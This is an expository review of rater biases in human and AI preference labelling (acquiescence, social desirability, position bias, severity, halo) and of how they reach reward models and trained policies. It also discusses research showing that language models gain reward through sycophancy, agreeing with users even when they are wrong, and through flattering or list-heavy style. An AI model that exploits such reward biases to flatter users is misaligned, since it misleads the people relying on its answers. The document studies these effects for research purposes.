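If raters give the approved answer when asked what matters to them, their stated criteria should differ from what they reward. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, October 2026) compared the two, using the importance sliders that PRISM's participants set at the start and the ratings they later gave. The analysis covered 1,396 participants, seven qualities and 29,347 answers from 21 models. It compared answers only when the same person had rated them for the same opening prompt, so differences between prompts or raters could not distort the comparison.

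They measured twelve features of each answer's text. Some stood in for qualities on the sliders, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. Others, such as length, had no matching slider. The table gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature, holding constant the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen.

| Feature of the answer | Related slider | Change in rating (points) |
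|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Participants put the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, yet cautionary phrases barely raised an answer's score and refusals lowered it. Answers with more cautionary phrases were not rated as safer either, so counting such phrases is a poor measure of safety. Since a person can sincerely want safe answers and dislike disclaimers, these results are not good evidence that participants praised safety only because they felt they should.

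Chen and colleagues mainly tested whether people who gave a quality more importance also rewarded it more. They first adjusted each person's sliders to show how much each quality mattered to that person relative to the other qualities. Using the text features, they found almost no link. Each additional standard deviation of importance went with only 0.09 more rating points per standard deviation of the matching feature (standard error 0.08).

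The researchers then replaced the text features with the average scores that other participants had given each model's answers for qualities such as creativity. With this measure, people who cared more about creativity gave higher ratings to the models that others found creative. The average link across the seven qualities was 0.93, and it fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong quality. Most of the apparent gap between people's stated priorities and their ratings therefore depended on how the researchers measured the qualities.

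People gave less weight to length if their comments in other conversations had asked for shorter answers, and more if they had asked for longer ones. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their software missed about four in five such requests, so the link is based on the minority that were fairly explicit.

Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for a weak link between priorities and ratings: people may not know what drives their own judgements, the features may be poor measures, averaging may distort the comparison, and preferences may change with the request. They do not consider social desirability, and the study does not isolate its effect because it did not vary how private or how judged the participants felt.

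The design would also miss the simplest form of the bias. If everyone overstated the importance of safety by 20 points, the people who cared most about it would still set their sliders highest, and the link with their ratings would hardly change. Only overstatement that differs between people would weaken the link. The strength of the link therefore can't show whether the average of 80.5 is inflated.

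The penalty for refusals was 1.18 points smaller in conversations about controversial topics, which also fits social desirability but does not prove it. Raters may have felt they ought to approve of caution there, or they may have reasonably thought that declining to take sides is sometimes the better answer.

### Agreeing with a question, and liking an answer that agrees

Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes to a question, whereas a liking for answers that agree with the user is a preference about content. A rater can have either one without the other. The two are easy to confuse because people often call a language model "acquiescent" when it agrees with its user, and may then blame acquiescent raters.

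Suppose a user writes that their new restaurant can't fail. Answer A agrees, while answer B points out that the rent is higher than the expected income. An acquiescent rater says yes when asked of either one, "Is this a good answer?" A rater who likes answers that agree with the user says yes only to A.

The rater model from earlier needs one more term to describe this taste:

score = slope_j × (quality + taste_j × agreement) + offset_j + noise

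Subtracting one answer's score from the other's gives

slope_j × [(q_A − q_B) + taste_j × (agreement_A − agreement_B)] + noise

The offset, which includes any acquiescence, cancels as before, but the rater's taste for agreement remains because the two answers differ in how much they agree. Suppose B is better by 0.3, A agrees fully (1) and B not at all (0), and the rater's taste is 0.5 with a slope of 1. A then leads by 0.2 and wins 55% of the time, compared with 43% without the taste. Swapping the order of the answers or asking which is worse doesn't change this.

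| Tendency | When a yes/no question is reversed | In a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | The error changes direction | Cancels |
| Social desirability | The error keeps its direction | Remains |
| Liking for agreement | The error keeps its direction | Remains |

Social desirability and a liking for agreement look the same in this table, and they can overlap. A rater may choose an answer that agrees with the user because contradicting people seems rude. Another may choose one that corrects the user because chatbots are known to flatter and a sensible person isn't supposed to fall for it.

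A polite answer is also easily mistaken for one that agrees. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separated the two in an experiment with 200 people. The material came from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants saw two replies, the original and a rewrite that acknowledged the user's point of view. Both replies told the user they were in the wrong.

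Participants rated the rewrites of human replies 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. Rewrites of language models' replies gained only 0.13 points, although the rewriting had increased their warmth by nearly as much. Reddit comments can be harsh, and a language model did the rewriting, so part of the larger gain may come from removing rudeness or improving the prose. Even participants who thought the user was in the wrong preferred the warmer replies overall, so sympathy with the user's side doesn't explain that preference.

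Isley and colleagues also found that the warmer rewrites scored higher on common measures of "social" sycophancy, such as validation and positivity. A study that uses these measures may therefore conclude that raters prefer flattery when they only wanted courtesy.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The claim that human feedback rewards sycophancy usually goes back to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants on text-writing tasks, and later researchers cite them for the finding that people prefer answers that agree with the user. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones in four datasets.

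In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta asked whether the agreement people preferred was inappropriate. They used conversations from HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers, and kept only those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, judged whether each claim was valid and rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

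The main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Gap (points) | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Equal | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
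| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

The gaps are small partly because so many pairs are ties. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was which answer was more agreeable would give that answer a reward about 0.36 higher in the first two datasets and 0.10 higher in the third. The effect of agreement itself could be smaller or larger, because more agreeable answers may also differ in length or accuracy, which the study did not control for.

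An answer that agrees with a true claim is correct, so it matters whether the claim is true. The next table shows the gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
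| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. This fits HH-RLHF, where the gap shrinks from about 15 points for valid claims to 3.4 for invalid moral ones. But in Chatbot Arena, the largest gap in the table is for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm.

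As the consequences of a claim became more serious, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 in Chatbot Arena. One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena's voters often judge answers to their own claims, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. But the datasets also contain different claims and answers from different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

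The most direct measure of sycophancy is whether an answer agreed when it should have objected. Preferred answers did this more often than rejected ones by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. These gaps are small partly because in at least 80% of pairs both answers did it or neither did. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who reliably spotted and disliked unwarranted agreement would choose that answer well under 50% of the time.

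Raters were much less forgiving of answers that wrongly challenged the user than of answers that wrongly agreed. When only one answer wrongly challenged the user, they chose it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. A reward model trained on such choices would penalize mistaken objections more than mistaken agreement. A language model that is unsure whether the user is right would then score better by agreeing, even if no rater wanted flattery in general.

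Community Alignment also has this problem. Among its American annotators, the gap was +10.1 points for invalid factual claims, though this comes from only 375 pairs. For contested claims that users made about themselves, the gap was −14.2 points, so these annotators preferred the answers that agreed less. The average of +1.5 points for the whole dataset masks preferences in both directions.

### The reliance on an AI grader

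All of these figures depend on how an AI grader classified the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared its labels for inappropriate agreement with the majority view of three of the paper's authors on 299 examples, and the two matched in 92% of cases. In all 24 mismatches, the grader labeled the agreement inappropriate and the majority did not. The grader therefore applies a somewhat broader definition, and some of the "inappropriate" agreement that raters preferred may have been acceptable.

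The scale used to measure the +10.6, +8.6 and +1.5 gaps is less reliable. When two other AI models graded the same pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, any two of the three graders matched on which answer was more agreeable, or on calling a tie, in only 54% to 61% of cases. Yet all three found a positive gap in every dataset, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment.

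Random grading errors would shrink the gaps towards zero, so the real preference could be stronger than measured. A mistake that all three graders share could inflate the gaps. For example, if all three mistake warmth for agreement, part of the gap may be the liking for courtesy that Isley and colleagues measured. Having people grade a few hundred of the pairs separately for agreement and warmth would help to distinguish a liking for agreement from a liking for courtesy.

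Also, nobody trained a reward model on the study's labels. Such a model could exaggerate a slight preference or miss it altogether. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate features of this kind.

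## Response styles in AI raters

Many preference labels now come from language models. An AI rater reads a prompt and one or two answers, then returns a score or a choice. A reward model can train on these labels as it would on a person's. Fatigue and concern about pay, two common explanations for response styles, don't apply to an AI rater. But it may still have response styles, because it learned from human writing and its answers depend on the wording and layout of the prompt.

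### Yes-saying and no-saying

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models on nine tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. Each question came in several wordings, such as "Is this clause valid or void?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" The paper concludes that the models tend to answer "no" in English, whether that means agreeing or disagreeing with the statement, and show no clear pattern in German or Polish.

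The paper's own counts suggest otherwise. The "disagree" wording asks whether the model disagrees that a clause is valid, so a "no" means the clause is valid. But the paper compares the number of "no" answers with how often the model chose "void" in the neutral wording, which is the wrong baseline. Comparing the two opposite wordings directly, as Hill and Roberts did with people, is simpler. A consistent model's shares of "yes" to the two wordings should add up to 100%.

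| Model (English tasks) | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% |

For the first four models, the shares of yes answers to the two versions add up to between 120% and 130%, so each model answered yes to both versions of at least a fifth of the questions. GPT-4o barely leans either way. In Polish, all five models lean towards yes, and in German the results are mixed.

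A model that answers yes to both versions may have a habit of agreeing, or it may have misread the word "disagree". *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) helps separate these explanations by comparing models with people on questionnaires that contain both plain and reversed statements. The median ordinary language model agreed more than people did by 0.21 human standard deviations. Decision models, which return a probability for each allowed option and write no text, ranged from −0.27 to +3.54. For several of them, nearly all of the excess agreement came from the reversed statements. A habit of agreeing would raise agreement with both kinds of statement, so these models probably misread the negations. Four decision models, including Jev 1.13, did agree more than people with both kinds.

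A model may rate someone else's work differently from how it answers a questionnaire about itself or an imagined person. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge whether feedback on 366 faulty student programs was valid. Most models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

AI raters accept invalid feedback partly because they miss mistakes and partly because they lean towards yes. The yes/no formula from earlier can separate the two. Suppose a rater accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones. With the same ability but no lean, it could get about 74% of each kind right. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback of any model (53.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%), which looks more like a stricter cut-off than better judgement. Only about 7.5% of the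 feedback was invalid, so a lean towards yes barely lowers overall accuracy and is easy to miss.

The prompt can also make an AI rater favour acceptance. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), an AI rater judged answers from two question-answering datasets, using a prompt that contained worked examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86.0% and 83.0% of the answers, which was 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than the human consensus. When the examples were balanced or mostly rejections, it stayed within 2.5 points of the consensus. Only one set of examples was mostly acceptances, so something else about that set may have contributed.

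### Social desirability

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire and varied how many items each prompt contained. The more items a prompt contains, the more obvious it is that personality is being assessed. Going from one item to twenty moved GPT-4's answers towards the more admired end of each trait by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test had a similar effect, even with one item.

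Larger and more recent models generally shifted more. Going from one item to ten shifted Llama 2 by 0.18 standard deviations and Llama 3 by 0.98. The study tested no models newer than the Claude 3 and Llama 3 generation, so it doesn't show whether the trend continued.

Yes-saying explains part of the shift. GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points on the five-point scale when all items were worded positively, and by 0.37 when all items were reversed. Averaging the two cancels the yes-saying and leaves about 0.57 points, so social desirability probably explains most of the shift.

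*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses a newer test that pairs 60 statements so that the two in each pair sound about equally admirable, then asks the model which one describes it better. In the rater model used earlier, both statements get the same bonus for respectability, so the bonus cancels out. The responses compared in preference labeling can rarely be matched this way, because a crude joke and a polite refusal, for example, can't be made equally respectable.

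### Position habit

Newer models' verdicts depend much less on the order of the answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 was the only model that gave consistent verdicts in more than 60% of cases when the answers were swapped. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt twice. The difference was 37 percentage points for one of their two older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) and 21 for the other. It was at most 6 for five models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B).

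All eight decision models in the study still had a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 points. Perplexity and Cloudflare each built one of these models from Qwen3.8-27B, which shows little position bias itself. Retraining may have brought the bias back, but decision models also skip the written explanation that the other raters gave, and Lukassen and colleagues can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

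AI raters may look less reliable when the answers are almost equally good. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries of 200 news articles, all adjusted to a similar length. When four AI raters had to choose one summary from each pair, swapping the order of the summaries reversed from 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their verdicts. None of the four is in the 2026 group of models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, so it is unclear how consistent those newer models would be on such close pairs.

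The favoured position also depended on the layout. In seven of eight combinations of rater and layout, the raters favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. Developers therefore can't assume that a position preference measured with one prompt will have the same direction with another.

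Evidence from smaller tests is harder to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), the first answer won most trials on 21 of 29 questions with GPT-4o-mini and on 17 with the newer GPT-4.1-mini. With so few questions, the difference between the models could easily be chance.

### Severity and halo

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared the severity of AI and human raters. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and their scores were compared with the essays' existing human scores. The models' averages ranged from 30 points above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 points below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). Yet all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation, so a developer who chooses a rater by correlation won't notice its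 severity.

Two trained people had scored each English essay, so the AI raters can be compared with them. The two people's average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the highest and lowest AI averages differed by 15% to 33% of it. The standard deviation of the averages was also 8 to 15 times as large for the models, which is a fairer comparison because a range over 11 models is naturally wider than a gap between two people.

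Severity did not hold steady across versions of the same model family.

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used social media comments that thousands of people had already rated for hatefulness. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which separates how hateful a comment is from how readily each rater flags comments as hateful. They fixed the comment and question values at those estimated from the human ratings, then placed nine AI models on the same scale, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median person. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more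 capable ones tended to flag less readily (a correlation of 0.52 between capability and the threshold for flagging).

The models applied the general label "hate speech" especially readily, but were less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanising or as calling for violence or genocide. Simple social desirability, a bias towards answers that look responsible, would probably have raised all of these ratings. A single offset per model would not correct for these differences between questions. Reversing the order of the questions made all but a few models stricter about flagging, though the change was clear only for the four least capable.

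AI raters also seem to avoid the ends of a scale. In *Probable but Not Valid*, 27.0% of people's answers were at the ends, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and at most 19.6% for any decision model. Sunkavalli found something similar on two of the four sets of English essays, where the models scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly. The pattern was absent on a third set and reversed on the fourth.

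Halo is the tendency to let one good quality raise all the scores. It matters for datasets such as HelpSteer2, whose raters score several qualities separately. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remains between a rater's scores for different qualities after accounting for how good the essay is. When models and trained people scored the same essays, the models showed less halo than the people. A first comparison had suggested that the models had at least as much, but it used different essays for the two groups.

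| English essays | AI raters | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli considers the question open because these values depend heavily on the calculation method. In a test on six cheaper models, asking about each quality in a separate prompt reduced the median halo effect from 0.31 to 0.16.

Even after allowing for severity, people and AI models have trouble rating different cases. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight people with 17 small open models rating summaries. It fitted a separate statistical model to each group, so the groups' severities are not comparable. How far each summary's ratings strayed from the statistical model's predictions can be compared, and these deviations correlated at only 0.15 between the groups. The AI models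 had more trouble judging a summary's faithfulness to its source, and people had more trouble judging its coherence.

### The same habit in every label

Using a single AI rater makes some response styles less harmful. If one model scores every answer, its severity cancels out in each comparison, so it can't reverse the order the way the lenient and strict human raters did in the earlier example. The exception is when the model's version changes partway through. If Sonnet 4.5 had scored one model's answers and Sonnet 4.6 the other's, a 133-point gap might have come from the raters.

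Habits that depend on the answer don't cancel, and they affect every label. Sunkavalli's figures show how much the number of raters matters. If the target is the average score that many such AI raters would give an essay, a single score from one rater typically misses it by about 98 points. Averaging ten scores from the same rater reduces the error only to 89, because repetition removes random variation but not the rater's severity or its reactions to particular essays. Averaging one score from each of ten different raters reduces it to 31.

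Averaging across raters, whether people or models, cancels out habits that differ between them but not habits they share. The 12 models' scores averaged 88 points below the human ones, and adding more models like them wouldn't close that gap. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of their 14 models rejected only 19.2% of invalid feedback, so voting didn't correct the models' tendency to say yes. Letting any four models veto an item raised that share to only 30.9%.

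*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports both habits that vary between AI raters and habits they share. Depending on the rater and the texts, its five AI raters picked the first text 11% to 92% of the time, so a mixed panel would partly cancel out this position bias. But all five chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that decision models and ordinary language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. A second AI rater is therefore a much weaker check than it may seem, even if it is a different model.

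The main advantage of an AI rater is that asking again is cheap. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, show why asking in both orders separates quality from position. Write the log-odds of choosing A as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing A. In the earlier notation,

log-odds when A comes first = gap + push

log-odds when A comes second = gap − push

Half the sum of the log-odds from the two orders is the gap in quality, and half the difference is the push toward the first answer. The two can't be separated using only one order. In the earlier example, a rater chose the better answer 82% of the time when it came first and 38% when it came second. The log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, which give the true gap of 0.5 and a push of 1.0, whereas averaging the percentages understated the gap. This correction is much easier with an AI rater, because a person who judges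 a pair once in each order gives two choices rather than two probabilities.

The developer still has to obtain the probabilities correctly. One method that takes little compute is to read them from the first word or symbol the model would write. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined 924 pairs on which a rater did not commit to a verdict. With this method, 89.7% of the verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the rater wrote out its response.

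Developers can also drop the pairs on which the verdict changes. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four AI raters' first verdicts matched the reference answer on 47% to 51% of these pairs, about as often as guessing would, so dropping them loses little. On the remaining pairs they matched it 60% to 69% of the time, so many consistent verdicts were still wrong.

Reversing the wording can cancel yes-saying in the same way if the model understands the reversed question. Several decision models in *Probable but Not Valid* apparently did not, so reversing the question would add another error for them.

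## What reward models and trained policies do with these habits

A reward model normally receives only a prompt, an answer and a label, with nothing to identify the rater, whether that rater is a person or an AI model. A rater's habit can therefore affect how the model ranks answers only if the habit makes the labels correlate with some feature of the text.

### When a habit reaches the reward

Since a regression reward model learns the average score, averaging the rater model over everyone who might have scored an answer gives

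learned reward = average slope × quality + average offset

If the developer assigns raters at random and their habits don't depend on the text, the average offset and slope are the same for every text. Leniency then raises all rewards by the same amount, and extreme responding stretches all differences by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. It can change only if the average offset or slope differs between kinds of text. This happens when the text affects who rates it, as when lenient raters get more of the short answers, or when it affects the habit itself, as when raters say yes mainly to answers they can't check.

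In a comparison, the same rater judges both answers, so a constant offset cancels however the developer assigns raters. A habit of favouring the second answer can still affect the reward model. An ordinary reward model scores one answer at a time, without data on the order in which the rater saw them, so the habit raises the scores of a particular kind of answer only if that kind appeared second more often. This may have happened in HelpSteer2, where raters preferred the second answer more often. If both explanations that Wang and colleagues offered for this are true, the habit slightly raised the scores of answers in the style of the stronger models, which wrote more of the second answers.

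Reward models can also have a position bias unrelated to where responses appeared on raters' screens. *One Bias After Another* (2026) moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and found a position bias in every reward model it tested, with deviations from 2% to 28%. The order of the options was part of the text the reward models scored. The bias may come from the underlying language model, so it isn't evidence that raters favoured a position.

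The text of an answer sometimes indicates who rated it. Only people who read German can rate German answers, so a reward model could learn those raters' average offset from the language alone. If they also shared a preference that other raters lacked, the model could learn it as a rule for German answers.

Extreme responding has a less obvious effect when raters have different tastes. Suppose one rater has a slope of 1.5 and adds 0.4 to the quality of an answer that agrees with the user, while another has a slope of 0.5 and subtracts 0.4. Their tastes average zero, but an answer that agrees gains

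(1.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 2 = 0.2

in the average score. The reward model learns a bonus for agreement because the rater who likes it uses more of the scale. The scale habit doesn't depend on the text here, but it gives that rater's taste more weight.

All of this assumes that the reward model can reproduce the average judgement on every text. Real reward models can't, which is sometimes useful. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses a reward model built on a rubric of described behaviours, and argues that such a model is less able to learn a bias that depends on information missing from the rubric.

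In a Bradley–Terry model, an evenly split vote should produce equal rewards. But *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models produced much the same reward gaps whether raters agreed or disagreed about a pair, even after training on every rater's label. A preference held by only a narrow majority of raters could therefore affect rewards more than the votes justify.

### What training does with a bonus

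At the optimum of the training objective, average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires the quantity

r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

to be equal for every answer y to a prompt x. Here π is the trained model's probability of the answer and π_ref is the starting model's. Solving for π gives

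π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward model adds a constant c to the reward of every answer to one prompt. This multiplies both each answer's unnormalized probability and Z by exp(c/β), so the two factors cancel. The leniency of the team that scored all the coding answers in the earlier example therefore has no effect on which coding answers the trained model writes. The constant would matter if the developer compared rewards across prompts, for example by keeping only answers above a fixed score.

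A bonus for some answers to a prompt doesn't cancel. If every answer with a certain feature gets an extra λ, training multiplies the odds of that feature by

exp(λ / β)

compared with the same training without the bonus. With λ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the factor is e² ≈ 7.4. A bonus of 0.1 is small, since in the Bradley–Terry model it corresponds to raters choosing the answer with the feature 52.5% of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal.

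| Share of answers with the feature, without the bonus | β = 0.5 (odds × 1.2) | β = 0.1 (odds × 2.7) | β = 0.05 (odds × 7.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.7% | 7% |
| 20% | 23% | 40% | 65% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% | 88% |

Real training stops before it reaches this optimum, so these figures show what the reward encourages rather than what a developer would observe.

Under this formula, multiplying all rewards by 0.79, as a position push of 1.0 does for small gaps, has the same effect as raising β from 0.05 to about 0.063. The language model learns the same preferences more weakly. A developer who tunes β by looking at the results would probably lower it to compensate, without knowing what had weakened them.

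### From labels to reward

The experiments that trace a bias from labels into a reward study preferences for features of text, such as lists, jargon or flattery, and none tests a response style. They still show how strongly a reward model picks up a pattern that meets the condition above.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran the cleanest of these experiments in *From Lists to Emojis*, controlling how much biased data the reward model was trained on. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4's preferences, and removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the formatting patterns under study. That left 71,600 pairs, to which they added a few where only the preferred answer had bold text or a list. Then they trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B and measured how often it scored an answer with the pattern above one without it.

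| Biased pairs added | Win rate of bold text | Win rate of lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% (about 100 pairs) | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% (about 1,000) | not tested | 79.5% |

The test used 200 answers per pattern, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the jump for lists after about 100 added pairs is far larger. So few pairs were enough partly because the cleaned dataset contained no lists. The added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and they all favored them. In ordinary preference data, where lists appear in both winning and losing answers, a hundred biased labels would probably matter much less.

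The reward model slightly preferred bold text even before any biased pairs were added. If this wasn't chance, the preference must have come from the underlying language model or from something that tends to accompany bold text. A preference in a reward model therefore doesn't prove that raters had it.

People's choices show similar but less extreme patterns. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found lists in 38.8% of preferred answers and 31.7% of rejected ones. The preferred and rejected answers also differed in length and quality, so the gap may not be due only to people liking lists.

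*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* isolated each feature with controlled edits. A language model rewrote an answer to make it longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote the result back towards the original, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting and differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the paper compared their majority verdicts with the scores of four reward models.

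The reward models and people disagreed least about lists, on only 12.6% of pairs. The reward models usually scored the list version higher, and people preferred it about as often. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did.

The overall disagreement of 39.4% makes the reward models look worse than they are, because a majority of three people is a noisy standard. If 60% of people preferred the same version in every pair, a reward model that always picked the more popular version would still disagree with three-person majorities 35% of the time. But this noise alone can't push disagreement above 50%, so the higher rates for jargon and vagueness reflect a real difference between the reward models' preferences and people's.

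The paper then looked for the source in 2,500 examples of the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, that answer was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* concludes that reward models may exaggerate small imbalances in their training data. That is plausible for jargon, which the training labels favor slightly and the reward models favor strongly. But the paper didn't remove the imbalance and retrain, so the reward models may have acquired the preference elsewhere, as with bold text. The people who judged the edited pairs also didn't supply the training labels, and may have liked jargon less than the people who did.

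In the paper's fix, GPT-4o added one of the features to rejected answers, and the reward models were trained further on pairs that ranked the original preferred answer above the altered rejected one. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points). Overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The repair slightly increased disagreement for two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Every added pair trains the reward model to associate the feature with a losing answer, which overcorrects when the model's preference for the feature was already no stronger than people's. Before applying the repair, a developer would need to know which feature to look for and measure how much people prefer it.

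Some of these biases are easier to find when the reward combines rubric items that each have their own coefficient, as in *From Constitutions to Control*. When the researchers fitted this reward to preference judgements that Google's Gemma model made using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, sycophancy got a positive coefficient, although the principles discourage it. They also fitted a version in which undesirable behaviours can't have positive coefficients. This removes the direct bonus for sycophancy, but the reward could still favour it indirectly, through a positive coefficient on a harmless-looking behaviour that often occurs with it.

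### From reward to trained model

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provided early evidence that training on human judgements changes a model's manner. The researchers told language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, asked crowdworkers whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and checked a sample themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones.

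This bias can pass to a reward model because it depends on how the answer is written. Raters who trust a confident tone give confident answers an advantage, while saying yes to every question about errors would lower the ratings of all answers equally. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, though this may be because good answers sound more confident.

To study how the reward affects the language model, Hosking and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command 52B, which was tuned on preference scores without RLHF. Llama 2's answers were more assertive than Command's answers of the same rated quality. The two models also differed in size, training data and developer, so Hosking and colleagues called the evidence preliminary.

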